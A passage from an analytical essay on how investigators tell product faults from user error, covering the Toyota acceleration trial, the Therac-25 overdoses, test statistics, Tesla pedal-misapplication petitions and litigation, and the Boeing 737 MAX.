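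Toyota's software expert told the jury that no realistic fault in the throttle system explained the crash, and that the safety checks would catch any realistic failure. The tests with Task X are a serious problem for the second claim, unless the death of a task doesn't count as a realistic failure. The first claim is stronger, because nobody had identified a bug that killed Task X in Bookout's car or in any other car on the road.

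The most detailed criticism came from David Cummings, an engineer who reviewed Barr's testimony and slides in an engineering magazine in December 2016. He accepted that the software probably contained bugs, as almost all large programs do, but argued that Barr had not connected any of them to the crash. His argument depends on where Bookout's foot was when Task X supposedly stopped running.

If the driver's foot was on the accelerator, the throttle would have been open. But when she moved it to the brake, the brake signal would have changed, and the echo check would have closed the throttle about 0.2 seconds later.

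If her foot was on the brake, the echo check might not have acted, but the throttle should already have been closed because she had to release the accelerator to reach the brake. Task X recalculated the throttle command every 8 milliseconds, so if moving her foot took a fifth of a second, the task would have run about 25 times and set the throttle to idle. If Task X stopped running after that, the command would have stayed at idle, and the brakes would have worked normally.

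If her foot was on neither pedal, the throttle would also have been at idle, except in the first few milliseconds after she released the accelerator. Even then, pressing the brake would have triggered the echo check.

The known facts fit the second and third possibilities best. Bookout had testified before the trial that she braked to slow down for the exit, and Barr believed the unwanted acceleration began on the ramp.

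Barr's alternative explanation was that memory corruption killed Task X and also changed the throttle command to a high value. He said corruption can do damage in several places, like a ricocheting bullet. This would answer the objection about the throttle being at idle, but it requires either two separate accidents or one that damaged both values. Cummings found no evidence for either in the trial materials.

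Barr also testified that the echo check was not completely reliable. He said the reasons were in his confidential report but did not give them to the jury, and the check worked as designed in every test he discussed. Unless those reasons are good, Cummings's argument leaves Barr's account of this crash with little support. The vehicle tests do not make up for this, because the test with the brake on shows what happens if Task X stops running while the throttle is open and the driver is braking. A driver who uses one pedal at a time would not normally get into that situation.

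Cummings had not seen Toyota's code, and he disclosed that several carmakers had hired his company since his review. Neither fact matters much to his argument about foot position, because it relies on Barr's own description of the software and readers can check the reasoning themselves. His case is weaker where he treats the low probability of Barr's theory as nearly enough to reject it, because an unlikely explanation can still be the best one if the alternatives are even less likely.

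The alternative explanation, pedal misapplication, is not especially unlikely. When NHTSA inspected Toyotas in 2010, it found 39 probable pedal errors and no electronic failures, although none of those crashes involved a 2005 Camry. The length of the event is also consistent with pedal error. A car at 60 miles per hour covers the ramp's roughly 1,000 feet in about 11 seconds, and Schmidt's account of pedal errors was meant to explain events of up to 12 seconds. However, Bookout had found the brake just before, and most pedal errors happen at low speed, so both facts count against this explanation. An engineer classifying this crash should probably call it "undetermined", with pedal misapplication somewhat more likely than a dead task.

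Cummings (2017) returned to the subject in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, warning other programmers that "highly questionable accusations" could damage their reputations too. Koopman published a rebuttal, which Chapman (2017) shared with a mailing list for safety engineers in *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*. In the same thread, one engineer complained that Cummings was in effect demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt in a civil case. This misses Cummings's main argument, which was that the plaintiffs had to show their explanation was more likely than not and had failed to do even that.

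### The verdict and the settlements

On October 24, 2013, the jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for the rights of others, so it was due to consider punitive damages next. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could do so.

Barr described the verdict as a decision that defects in Toyota's software had directly caused the crash. The jury found the throttle system at fault, but it isn't clear how much the software evidence contributed. Esdale, who spoke to the jurors afterwards, thought the verdict depended partly on the skid marks.

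Another jury cleared Toyota the same month in a case about a 2006 Camry, according to *Jury Finds Toyota Not Liable in Camry Driver's Death* (2013). The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a brake override. Only the Oklahoma jury heard evidence of software defects, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other.

After losing in Oklahoma, Toyota began negotiating over the remaining injury cases. Bagnara's *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability* (2021) puts their number at about 300, while Barr estimated about 500 shortly after the verdict. Koopman reports that courts put the federal trials on hold, so no other jury had considered the software evidence by his September 2014 lecture.

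Toyota agreed to two larger payments without admitting that its software was at fault. In December 2012, it agreed to a $1.6 billion settlement with owners who claimed financial losses, but it denied their claims. In March 2014, it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation into whether it had misled the public about safety defects. That case concerned floor mats and sticking pedals, not electronics. Companies also settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial, so the settlements are weak evidence about what caused any of the crashes.

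### How far the two audits conflict

| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can the electronics open the throttle wide and leave no trouble code? | Did a software fault probably cause this crash? |
| Code analysed | Main processor, mainly for the 2005 Camry | Main processor, operating system and monitor chip, for several models |
| Time spent on the software | 4 months | About 18 months |
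| Working for | NHTSA | People suing Toyota |
| Standard of proof | No fixed threshold, but the engineers looked for evidence of a specific fault | More likely than not |

The two audits conflict less than the headlines did. NASA had not ruled out a dangerous malfunction in the main processor, and Barr showed in much more detail how one could happen and why the safety checks might miss it. Barr's findings support NASA's decision not to clear the system.

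The two audits disagree about how the 2005 Camry worked. Barr's account deserves more weight on the memory protection, the use of the stack and the duplicate copy of the throttle command, because his team had longer to study the code and NASA had relied on Toyota for information about at least the first two. NASA would probably have been less confident that a stack overflow would simply restart the processor if it had known how little stack space was left.

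Each audit also had a possible source of bias. Barr's clients stood to gain if he found a defect, and NASA got much of its information from Toyota, which had an interest in the opposite result. Bias is less likely to have affected the code measurements and vehicle test results than the conclusions about Bookout's crash, because Toyota's experts could examine the same code and repeat the same tests.

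The main remaining disagreement is about how often the software failed on the road. NASA thought the electronics were unlikely to have caused large throttle openings, while Barr testified that faults in the throttle system were a cause of unintended acceleration. After the verdict, he wrote that his team had found the specific defects that NASA could not. His team did find defects that could make the throttle stick, but he had told the jury that he could not be certain which defect caused this crash. Neither audit measured how often Task X stopped running in normal use.

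Event data recorders are of limited help here. Task X read the accelerator pedal, so if it stopped running, a recorder that depended on it might store an old pedal reading, which is another example of a common-mode fault. But Barr's theory is about drivers who were braking, and in most of the probable pedal errors that NHTSA identified in 2010, the recorder showed no braking. The task's failure could explain those crashes only if it also corrupted the brake record, or if the drivers had not braked.

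Complaints about stalling might have been a better test. In the vehicle tests, the death of any one of four other tasks stalled the engine. If random bit flips were killing tasks, and each task was equally exposed, there should have been about four sudden stalls for every death of Task X, and the car should have started normally afterwards. Stack overflows might not affect all tasks equally, so the ratio could be different. But if dead tasks caused hundreds of runaways, investigators should also have been able to find many of these stalls. Toyota could have made the search much easier by keeping the error codes that the operating system produced when something went wrong with a task. The engine software discarded most of them.

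## What does it prove when a failure cannot be reproduced?

Nobody has seen Toyota's Task X stop by itself in a car, but that does not prove it never did. In 1986, the maker of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation, wrongly ruled out a failure on much the same grounds. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

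On March 21, 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to give a patient 180 rads with an electron beam. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e", and pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen, which showed "beam ready". When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the same thing happened. Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the treatment.

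Two engineers from the maker, AECL, tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. They suggested that the man had received an electric shock, but an independent engineering firm found no electrical fault that could have caused one. The hospital started using the machine again on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction and got the same message while treating another patient, who died three weeks later.

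The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they reproduced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on how fast she edited the screen. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to cause it at will. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the error, and AECL succeeded only after Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

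### Eight seconds of editing

The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which programs use shared data. An X-ray treatment needs a much stronger electron beam than an electron treatment, because the beam must strike a metal target to produce the X-rays. The machine therefore had to match the beam to the position of a turntable, which put the right equipment in the beam's path. One program set the beam and another moved the turntable.

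1. The operator enters "x" and completes the form. The keyboard program stores the treatment mode and marks the data entry as complete.
2. The program that sets the beam reads the stored mode and chooses the values for X-rays. It then starts setting the bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. A timing routine runs several times during those 8 seconds. It checks for edits only while a certain flag is on, and it switches that flag off at the end of its first run.
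4. The operator changes "x" to "e" after the first run. The screen and the stored mode both change, but the timing routine no longer checks for edits.
5. The turntable program reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The magnets finish. The beam program finds the data entry marked as complete and moves on without reading the mode again.

The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and the software apparently had no check for a mismatch. Someone who typed slowly could test the machine all day without hitting the few seconds in which the fault could occur. The operator had become faster with practice, so she was more likely to trigger it than when she was a beginner.

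An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students were using it, then not at all for months. The physicist there, Frank Borger, eventually traced this to the unusual ways students edited the screen. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance. Someone who noticed only that the trouble came and went with the students could easily have called it user error.

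### How much a clean test rules out

A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. According to Leveson and Turner, a routine ran several hundred times while the machine was getting ready, adding one to a counter each time. Another program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator happened to press the "set" button at that instant, the software skipped the check and could turn on the beam with the turntable in the wrong place.

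If a press was equally likely to coincide with any pass, each press had a 1 in 256 chance, or about 0.4 percent, of skipping the check. Someone who left the turntable in the wrong place and pressed the button 100 times would have had a 68 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would have needed about 765 presses for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault.

The same calculation gives a general rule. If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

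(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, when p is small

If a system runs n times without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first accident. If each patient counts as one trial, the bound is 3/500, so this record could not rule out a serious overdose for one patient in 170. Likewise, 300 clean runs of an AI agent are compatible with a failure rate of 1 percent.

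The bound applies only if the trials resemble later use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) stresses that test cases must be statistically representative of what users will do. Hundreds of treatments by a slower typist would provide little evidence of how the software behaves with a faster one.

Testers also have to be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a drug trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from the fact that it found none. The Therac-25 showed an underdose during its worst overdoses because the intense beam saturated its sensors. Hager's own instrument also saturated and at first read only 804 rads.

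For a car, hours of driving can take the place of trials. Suppose a fault occurs at random once in 100 million driving hours, an invented rate. The table shows why such a fault can be almost impossible to find in a test and still cause crashes every year.

| Driving hours | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, a test programme | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
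| 160 million, one year for a large fleet | 1.6 | 80% |
| 300 million | 3 | 95% |

Toyota actually tested for much longer than 10,000 hours. Koopman cites about 35 million miles of whole-vehicle testing, which is about 1.2 million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. Even if no car ran away in all that time, by the 3/n bound the tests could not rule out up to about 400 runaways a year in a fleet that drives 160 million hours a year. This is not an estimate of how many runaways there were.

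Faults that cause errors this rarely may be common in software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Programmers find and fix the faults that often cause errors first, so those left in a finished product are mostly ones that tests seldom reveal.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that if someone starts with no particular opinion about the software and sees it run for t hours without a failure, they should expect a 50 percent chance that it will run for another t hours without one. On this basis, it would take a billion hours of failure-free testing to expect even a 50 percent chance of another billion hours without a failure. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a good record for very similar products or a simple design.

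### Combining a test with what was already known

Bayes' rule shows how far a clean test should change an investigator's mind about a particular crash. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here the odds compare a vehicle fault with a driver's mistake. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a fault caused the crash, divided by its probability if the driver's mistake did.

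In the earlier example, a hidden fault caused two of a fleet's 200 crashes, so the odds of a fault in any one crash start at 2 to 198, a probability of 1 percent. Engineers then drive the car from one of these crashes for 10,000 hours without a failure. The chance of this result is 99.99 percent if the car has the rare fault in the table and 100 percent if it has no fault. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9999, which lowers the probability of a fault from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent.

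The driver is still much more likely to be the cause, but that is because of the base rate, which is how often drivers cause such crashes in general. A carmaker that says "we tested the car and found nothing, so it was the driver" may well be right, but the test adds almost no support for that conclusion.

A high base rate of driver error also means that one good piece of evidence for a fault may not be enough. Suppose a bystander saw the brake lights on, and such a report is 50 times more likely if the car ran away than if the driver pressed the wrong pedal. The report would raise the probability that the car ran away from 1 percent to about 34 percent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 96 percent.

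Investigators have to be careful where they get their base rate of pedal error. According to the National Academies, when NHTSA found no physical evidence of a fault in older cases of sudden acceleration, it usually attributed them to pedal error. If an investigator counts those cases as known pedal errors, the failure to find a fault in earlier cars becomes evidence against a fault in the next one. Investigators can get a much better base rate from cases in which a recorder or video shows what the driver did.

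The base rate is also misleading if reports of earlier failures don't reach the people who need them. Hager said that after the first Tyler accident he asked AECL whether it knew of other overexposures, and its staff said no. Leveson and Turner find this odd, because AECL must at least have known about accidents in Hamilton, Ontario, and in Yakima. A month before the first Tyler accident, AECL had told the Yakima hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused a patient's burns. One reason it gave was that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

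### Testing the suspected trigger

A test without a failure is much stronger evidence against a theory when it recreates the conditions that are supposed to cause the failure. If a theory predicts that a certain action will make the machine fail half the time, the chance of ten tries without a failure is 1 in 1,024. An investigator who began with even odds should then put them at about 1,000 to 1 against the theory. NASA's tests with strong radio fields, in which no Camry sped up, are therefore better evidence against radio interference than the same number of hours of ordinary driving would be.

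A failed attempt to reproduce a fault is evidence against it only if the testers used the right trigger. The AECL engineer who called after the second Tyler accident had a description of the problem but typed too slowly to reproduce it. His result was evidence against the theory that any edit would cause the fault, but not against the theory that a fast edit would. People who suspect a fault should specify the trigger before the test, because if they add a new condition after each clean result, no test can count against their theory.

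AECL treated its inability to reproduce the Tyler overdose as a reason to dismiss it, but it had already accepted a hardware failure that it could not reproduce as the explanation for the 1985 accident in Hamilton. It blamed that accident on a brief failure of a microswitch that sensed the turntable's position, although its engineers found nothing wrong with the switch. It modified the machine and claimed that this had made it at least 100,000 times safer. A US official later thought the real cause of the accident was probably the counter fault found at Yakima. Leveson and Turner point out that engineers can always blame a software error on a passing hardware fault if the machine keeps no record of its internal state.

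### Gilbert's demonstration and Exponent's reply

Reproducing a failure can also mislead, because it can appear to prove more than it does. David Gilbert's testimony to Congress in February 2010 is an example. In *Toyota Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, Gilbert (2010) says he created the two pedal short circuits that NASA later studied, using a resistor for the first. In all four Toyotas he tested, the computer did not detect the first short, and when he briefly added the second, the throttle opened fully without a trouble code.

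Gilbert called these results preliminary and acknowledged that four cars could not represent all Toyotas. He said the results showed that sudden acceleration was possible in the cars he tested, and he asked for more research. ABC News made a stronger claim, reporting that he had found a design flaw "linked to" runaway Toyotas.

Toyota's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to reply. Exponent's *Evaluation of the Gilbert Demonstration* (2010) confirms the basic result in a 2010 Avalon. A 2007 Camry did detect the second short, but Exponent prevented this by adding another resistor. Exponent also found that ABC had filmed the jump in engine speed while the car was parked and edited the shot into a driving scene. This is a fair criticism of the broadcast, but it does not affect Gilbert's finding, which Exponent reproduced.

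Exponent mainly argued that the faults would hardly ever arise by themselves. In the Avalon, the first short needed a resistance of about 50 to 250 ohms. Exponent counted six separate events that all had to happen in the right order, and called the sequence "extraordinarily unlikely".

The count of six is too high, because the events are not independent. It includes damage to the insulation of each signal wire and, separately, a connection between the two wires. The tin whisker that NASA later found in a Camry pedal had the same effect as all three, and its resistance of 248 ohms was just inside the range that Exponent had measured for the Avalon. The two cars may respond differently, and the Camry pedal lacked the second fault. But Exponent had considered even the first fault, with a resistance in the right range, highly unlikely outside a laboratory.

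Exponent made a stronger argument when it said that faults of this kind would leave traces. Drivers often reported that the car behaved normally after they restarted it, but restarting a car does not repair a damaged wire. Gilbert had not examined any cars from real incidents for such damage.

Exponent also produced the same effect in a Mercedes, a BMW, a Honda, a Subaru and a Chrysler, with slightly different resistors. If other makes have the same weakness, it cannot by itself explain why Toyota drew more complaints. The weakness could still be harmful, because all six carmakers could have a design that fails to detect a dangerous fault.

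Safety Research & Strategies' *Response to Toyota and Exponent Regarding Dr. David Gilbert’s preliminary report* points out that Toyota had told NHTSA its system would enter a fail-safe mode if the throttle opened on its own. Gilbert's demonstration disproved this, since one counterexample refutes a claim that something cannot happen. But Sean Kane, the president of Safety Research & Strategies, agreed that any connection with drivers' complaints "still needs to be determined".

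Gilbert's wiring would have opened the throttle whether such faults occurred on the road every week or never, so his success has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about what caused any real crash. Hager's reproduction of Malfunction 54 was much stronger evidence. He used only keystrokes that an operator would make in ordinary work, and he got the same error message and a massive overdose. The operator also remembered making those keystrokes just before the accident.

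Finding out whether Gilbert's faults occurred on the road required inspecting parts from real cars. Exponent reported finding no such damage in the parts it had inspected so far, but did not say how many it had inspected or where they came from. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continued Interview of Shukri Souri* (2010), one of the report's co-authors estimated that Exponent had opened hundreds of engine computers to look for whiskers. He did not know whether any came from cars that had reportedly accelerated on their own.

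If Exponent had opened 300 computers from ordinary cars and found no shorts, the 3/n bound would still allow for a short in up to one car in 100. Even a much rarer short could explain some crashes. Parts from cars whose drivers had complained would have been a far better sample, because a fault that causes runaways should be much more common in those cars. The whisker NASA found was in the pedal of one such car, not in the engine computer.

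## When is a user's mistake the product of the design?

Suppose the car's recorder, a video and a mark on the driver's shoe all show that she pressed the accelerator when she meant to brake. "User error" accurately describes the crash, but the description is incomplete if the car's design made that mistake more likely.

A single crash can't show this, since people press the wrong pedal in every make of car. The evidence has to come from rates. Either similar drivers make the mistake more often with this product than with comparable ones, or they make it less often after the maker changes the design, as seems to have happened when Audi installed its shift interlock. The same comparison shows how much the design matters:

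share of mistakes due to the design = 1 − (rate with the other design ÷ rate with this design)

If drivers hit the wrong pedal three times in ten million parking manoeuvres in one car and once in ten million in another, the design accounts for two thirds of the mistakes in the first car. Nobody can tell which mistakes those are, but for any one crash caused by a wrong pedal in that car, there is about a 67 percent chance that it would not have happened in the other. That chance exceeds 50 percent only when a design more than doubles the rate of mistakes.

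Even in the worse car here, 9,999,997 of the ten million manoeuvres go well, so its maker could truthfully reply, as makers often do, that nearly all its customers use the product safely.

### Lakafossis's theory of the hovering foot

In March 2023 Costas Lakafossis, an engineer and accident investigator in Athens, asked NHTSA to recall every Tesla built since 2013. Unlike Ronald Belt, he accepted that the drivers had pressed the accelerator. In his *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to recall all Tesla cars* (2023), he argued that one-pedal driving and automatic braking had trained them to do it. His explanation has five steps:

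1. Over a few weeks, a new owner gets used to letting the car slow itself, and she stops moving her foot to the brake when she parks.
2. As she prepares to park, she lifts her foot and leaves it hovering just above the accelerator.
3. The car brakes by itself.
4. She feels the car slow and feels a pedal under her foot. In every car she drove before, those two sensations together meant that she was on the brake.
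5. She wants to stop sooner, so she presses harder. The motor is strong and almost silent, which leaves her little warning and very little time.

In Richard Schmidt's account, the driver aims for the brake and misses, whereas in Lakafossis's she never moves her foot over to the brake. Only Lakafossis's account therefore predicts that the car will be slowing, with neither pedal pressed, just before the accelerator reading rises. Investigators can check vehicle logs for this pattern.

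The one log Lakafossis discusses, from the 2019 Atlanta driveway crash, only partly supports his argument. He points out that the car rolled at a constant 6 miles per hour for 3.5 seconds while the driver touched neither pedal. Her foot may well have been hovering. But if the speed was constant, she did not feel the car slow down just before she pressed the pedal, so the cue in step 4 was missing.

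Another possible clue is NHTSA's 2021 finding that about half of the Tesla crashes happened within the driver's first six months with the car. Its significance depends on how much of the driving new owners did. If they did a sixth of it, their crash rate was about five times that of other owners. If they did 40 percent, as they might have in a fast-growing fleet, their rate was only about one and a half times as high. Even a much higher rate could reflect unfamiliarity rather than the design, because people make more mistakes in any car they don't yet know. New owners of cars without one-pedal driving would be the right comparison group.

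Lakafossis wanted Tesla to add a software interlock that would require the driver to press the brake before the car could come to a complete stop or shift into reverse. He cited the shift interlocks of the 1980s as the precedent. His interlock would work mainly by keeping drivers in the habit of braking, and would do little when a driver was making a mistake.

### The denial of March 2026

NHTSA rejected the petition, which covered 2,259,157 cars, on March 18, 2026. NHTSA's *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026) gives three main reasons.

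Most makers of electric cars offer one-pedal driving, so Teslas are not unusual in having it. This weakens the case for singling out Tesla, but if one-pedal driving confuses drivers, it could be confusing them in every make that has it. To find out, the agency would have to compare electric cars that have it with cars that don't.

NHTSA also found only "a handful of collisions" that might fall within the alleged defect, and the data showed that those cars had responded properly to the driver's inputs. Their proper response does not answer Lakafossis, who never claimed otherwise. The small number reflects how narrowly NHTSA defined the defect. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2023) described it as sudden acceleration that coincides with a shift between drive and reverse without braking. That definition excludes a driver who rolls forward into a parking space with her foot over the accelerator,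 which is the case Lakafossis's theory describes. He partly invited the narrow definition by asking for an interlock on reverse gear.

NHTSA's best argument was that it knew of no evidence that the interlock would have prevented these crashes. Lakafossis had offered a plausible mechanism and a precedent, but no measurements. The denial is easy to defend because NHTSA is allowed to consider how likely it is to find enough evidence to establish a defect (Federal Register, 2026).

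But the agency's summary does not give the rate of pedal misapplication in Teslas, other electric cars or petrol cars, so it doesn't show whether one-pedal driving makes the mistake more common. NHTSA's 2021 statement that there was "no evidence of a design factor" behind the mistakes doesn't show this either, because it came from a review of Tesla crashes alone.

The fleet is large enough for a useful comparison. At an invented rate of one wrong-pedal crash per 10,000 cars each year, 2.26 million cars would have about 226 crashes a year. Chance would rarely move that total by more than 30, so even a 25 percent increase would stand out. Counting properly is difficult because complaints rise and fall with publicity, and because more slips end in crashes in a powerful car, even if its drivers slip no more often than others.

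Tesla could avoid both problems by using its own data. The 2023 letter asked Tesla when it had removed and later restored the driver's choice of regenerative braking strength (how hard the car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator). With those dates, Tesla could compare the same models, and sometimes the same drivers, under different settings. It could also count brief wrong presses that did not end in a crash, which would be far more common than crashes. Until somebody publishes such figures, the verdict on one-pedal driving should be "undetermined".

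China's market regulator had acted on much the same suspicion in May 2023. Yicai Global's *Tesla to Recall Over 1.1 Million Cars in China* (2023) reports that the regulator found defects that might make drivers more likely to press the accelerator by mistake for too long. Tesla agreed to send new software that let drivers choose weaker regenerative braking and warned them about long, deep presses of the accelerator. The regulator said only that the defects might increase the risk, so its decision is no better evidence of the error rate than NHTSA's. But if wrong-pedal crashes per car fell in China after the update, Lakafossis's case would be considerably stronger, although it would be hard to tell whether the braking option or the warning was responsible.

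### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The plane had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), designed to push the nose down if the plane pitched up too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor, a small vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle of the oncoming air. On this plane the vane read about 21 degrees too high.

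MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to force the nose down. When the captain countered this with the trim switches on his control wheel, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds after he let go, and started again. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing at first stressed what the crew had or had not done. The day before the crash, a different crew had met the same fault in the same plane. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Switching it off was an existing procedure for a runaway tail trim, and Boeing asked whether the crew that crashed had followed it. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The following month, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed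 the procedures.

The landing the day before shows only that a crew could survive the fault, while Boeing's safety assessment depended on most crews surviving it. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would make MCAS do this by mistake. A false reading also shakes the control column and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so real crews had to find the trim problem among several alarms. On all three flights, including the one that landed, the pilots responded differently from how Boeing had assumed they would.

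Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its final report of October 2019. They include Boeing's mistaken assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, and the missing information in the manual, but also a repair shop's faulty calibration of the sensor and the crew's poor handling and communication.

Investigators of the Ethiopian crash disagreed about the pilots' role. Ethiopia's final report of December 2022 named the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause. The American board accepted that MCAS was part of the cause, but objected that the report neglected the crew's part. The crew had left the engines at high power and, in the board's view, could have recovered by following the existing procedures. Both positions can be right, because the plane should not have needed the crew to save it, even if they could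 have.

Figures in a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee show why even a low error rate should worry a designer. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that an unchanged MAX fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. An investigator of any one of those crashes could truthfully write that most pilots would have responded correctly.

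Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time their readings showed a steep angle. The system no longer depends on every crew diagnosing a fault while several alarms are going off, whether or not the crews who failed to do so were to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes how people can blame the nearest human after an accident, even when that person had only limited control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its reputation.

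One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room made it look shut. The light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve. Operators who trusted the light made the accident worse, and much of the early blame fell on them.

Elish describes a pattern in how people assign blame, but this does not show that the operator is innocent in any given case. Some users do ignore clear warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Tesla's Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury readily cleared Tesla.

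How often users make a mistake also helps show whether the design is responsible. If one user in 10,000 ignores a warning, the cause is probably that user, but if a third ignore it, the maker should expect more users to do the same, and a product that is safe only when people obey the warning is badly designed. A high rate doesn't excuse a user who understood the danger, because the user and the design can both be at fault.

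### How a jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

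McGee had repeatedly triggered Autopilot's inattention warnings and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. He is therefore much less sympathetic than the Lion Air pilots, who had never heard of MCAS. But he testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in its way.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those sums are Tesla's third of a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla owes $242.6 million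 despite having the smaller share of the fault.

The jury used the percentages to divide responsibility, which depends on how far each party fell short of what it should have done. They do not measure causation, since McGee's inattention and Autopilot's shortcomings could both be but-for causes of the crash.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features. The argument for each feature depends on what McGee would have done if the car had included it.

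| Missing feature | How it might have prevented the crash | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads | McGee would have been driving without Autopilot, and might not have looked away | He might have reached for the phone anyway |
| A camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road | It could have warned him or ended the use of Autopilot earlier | He had already ignored other warnings |
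| Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane | The car could have stopped or slowed before hitting the Tahoe | It would have had to overrule his foot on the accelerator |

Geofencing seems the most persuasive of the three. Its effect does not depend on McGee obeying a warning, and his testimony suggests that he looked away partly because he trusted the system.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on February 20, 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented such reckless driving. It also says that ordinary buyers did not expect these features, and that braking for objects outside the lane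 could make cars stop for nonexistent threats and cause rear-end collisions.

Phantom braking is a real drawback of that feature. The argument based on what other cars had is weaker. Cadillac's Super Cruise had used a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways since 2017, so at least one competitor had shown that both were practical. And as with one-pedal driving, a common design can still cause mistakes. Florida law judges a product by the technical knowledge of its time, but that knowledge can include safer designs that most makers have not adopted.

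Tesla's lawyers also warned that the verdict would "chill innovation" (Fortune, 2025). Such liability might well discourage some makers from offering driver assistance, but it also gives them a reason to restrict it to roads the systems can handle. One verdict is too little evidence to say which effect would be larger.

### Engineering that works whoever is at fault

A carmaker can make the next crash less likely without settling these arguments. Lakafossis distinguishes preventing the driver's mistake, as an interlock does, from letting it happen but having the car respond in time. Several systems take the second approach.

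Brake override is the simplest safeguard. In the Teslas that NHTSA reviewed in 2021, pressing both pedals cuts the motor's torque to zero if the driver pressed the accelerator first, or within a tenth of a second of the brake. If the driver is already braking and then presses the accelerator, the computer limits the motor to 250 newton-metres and 50 kilowatts, and 19 to 38 pounds of force on the brake will hold the car still. This protects a driver whose foot presses both pedals, but not the many drivers in the review who never braked.

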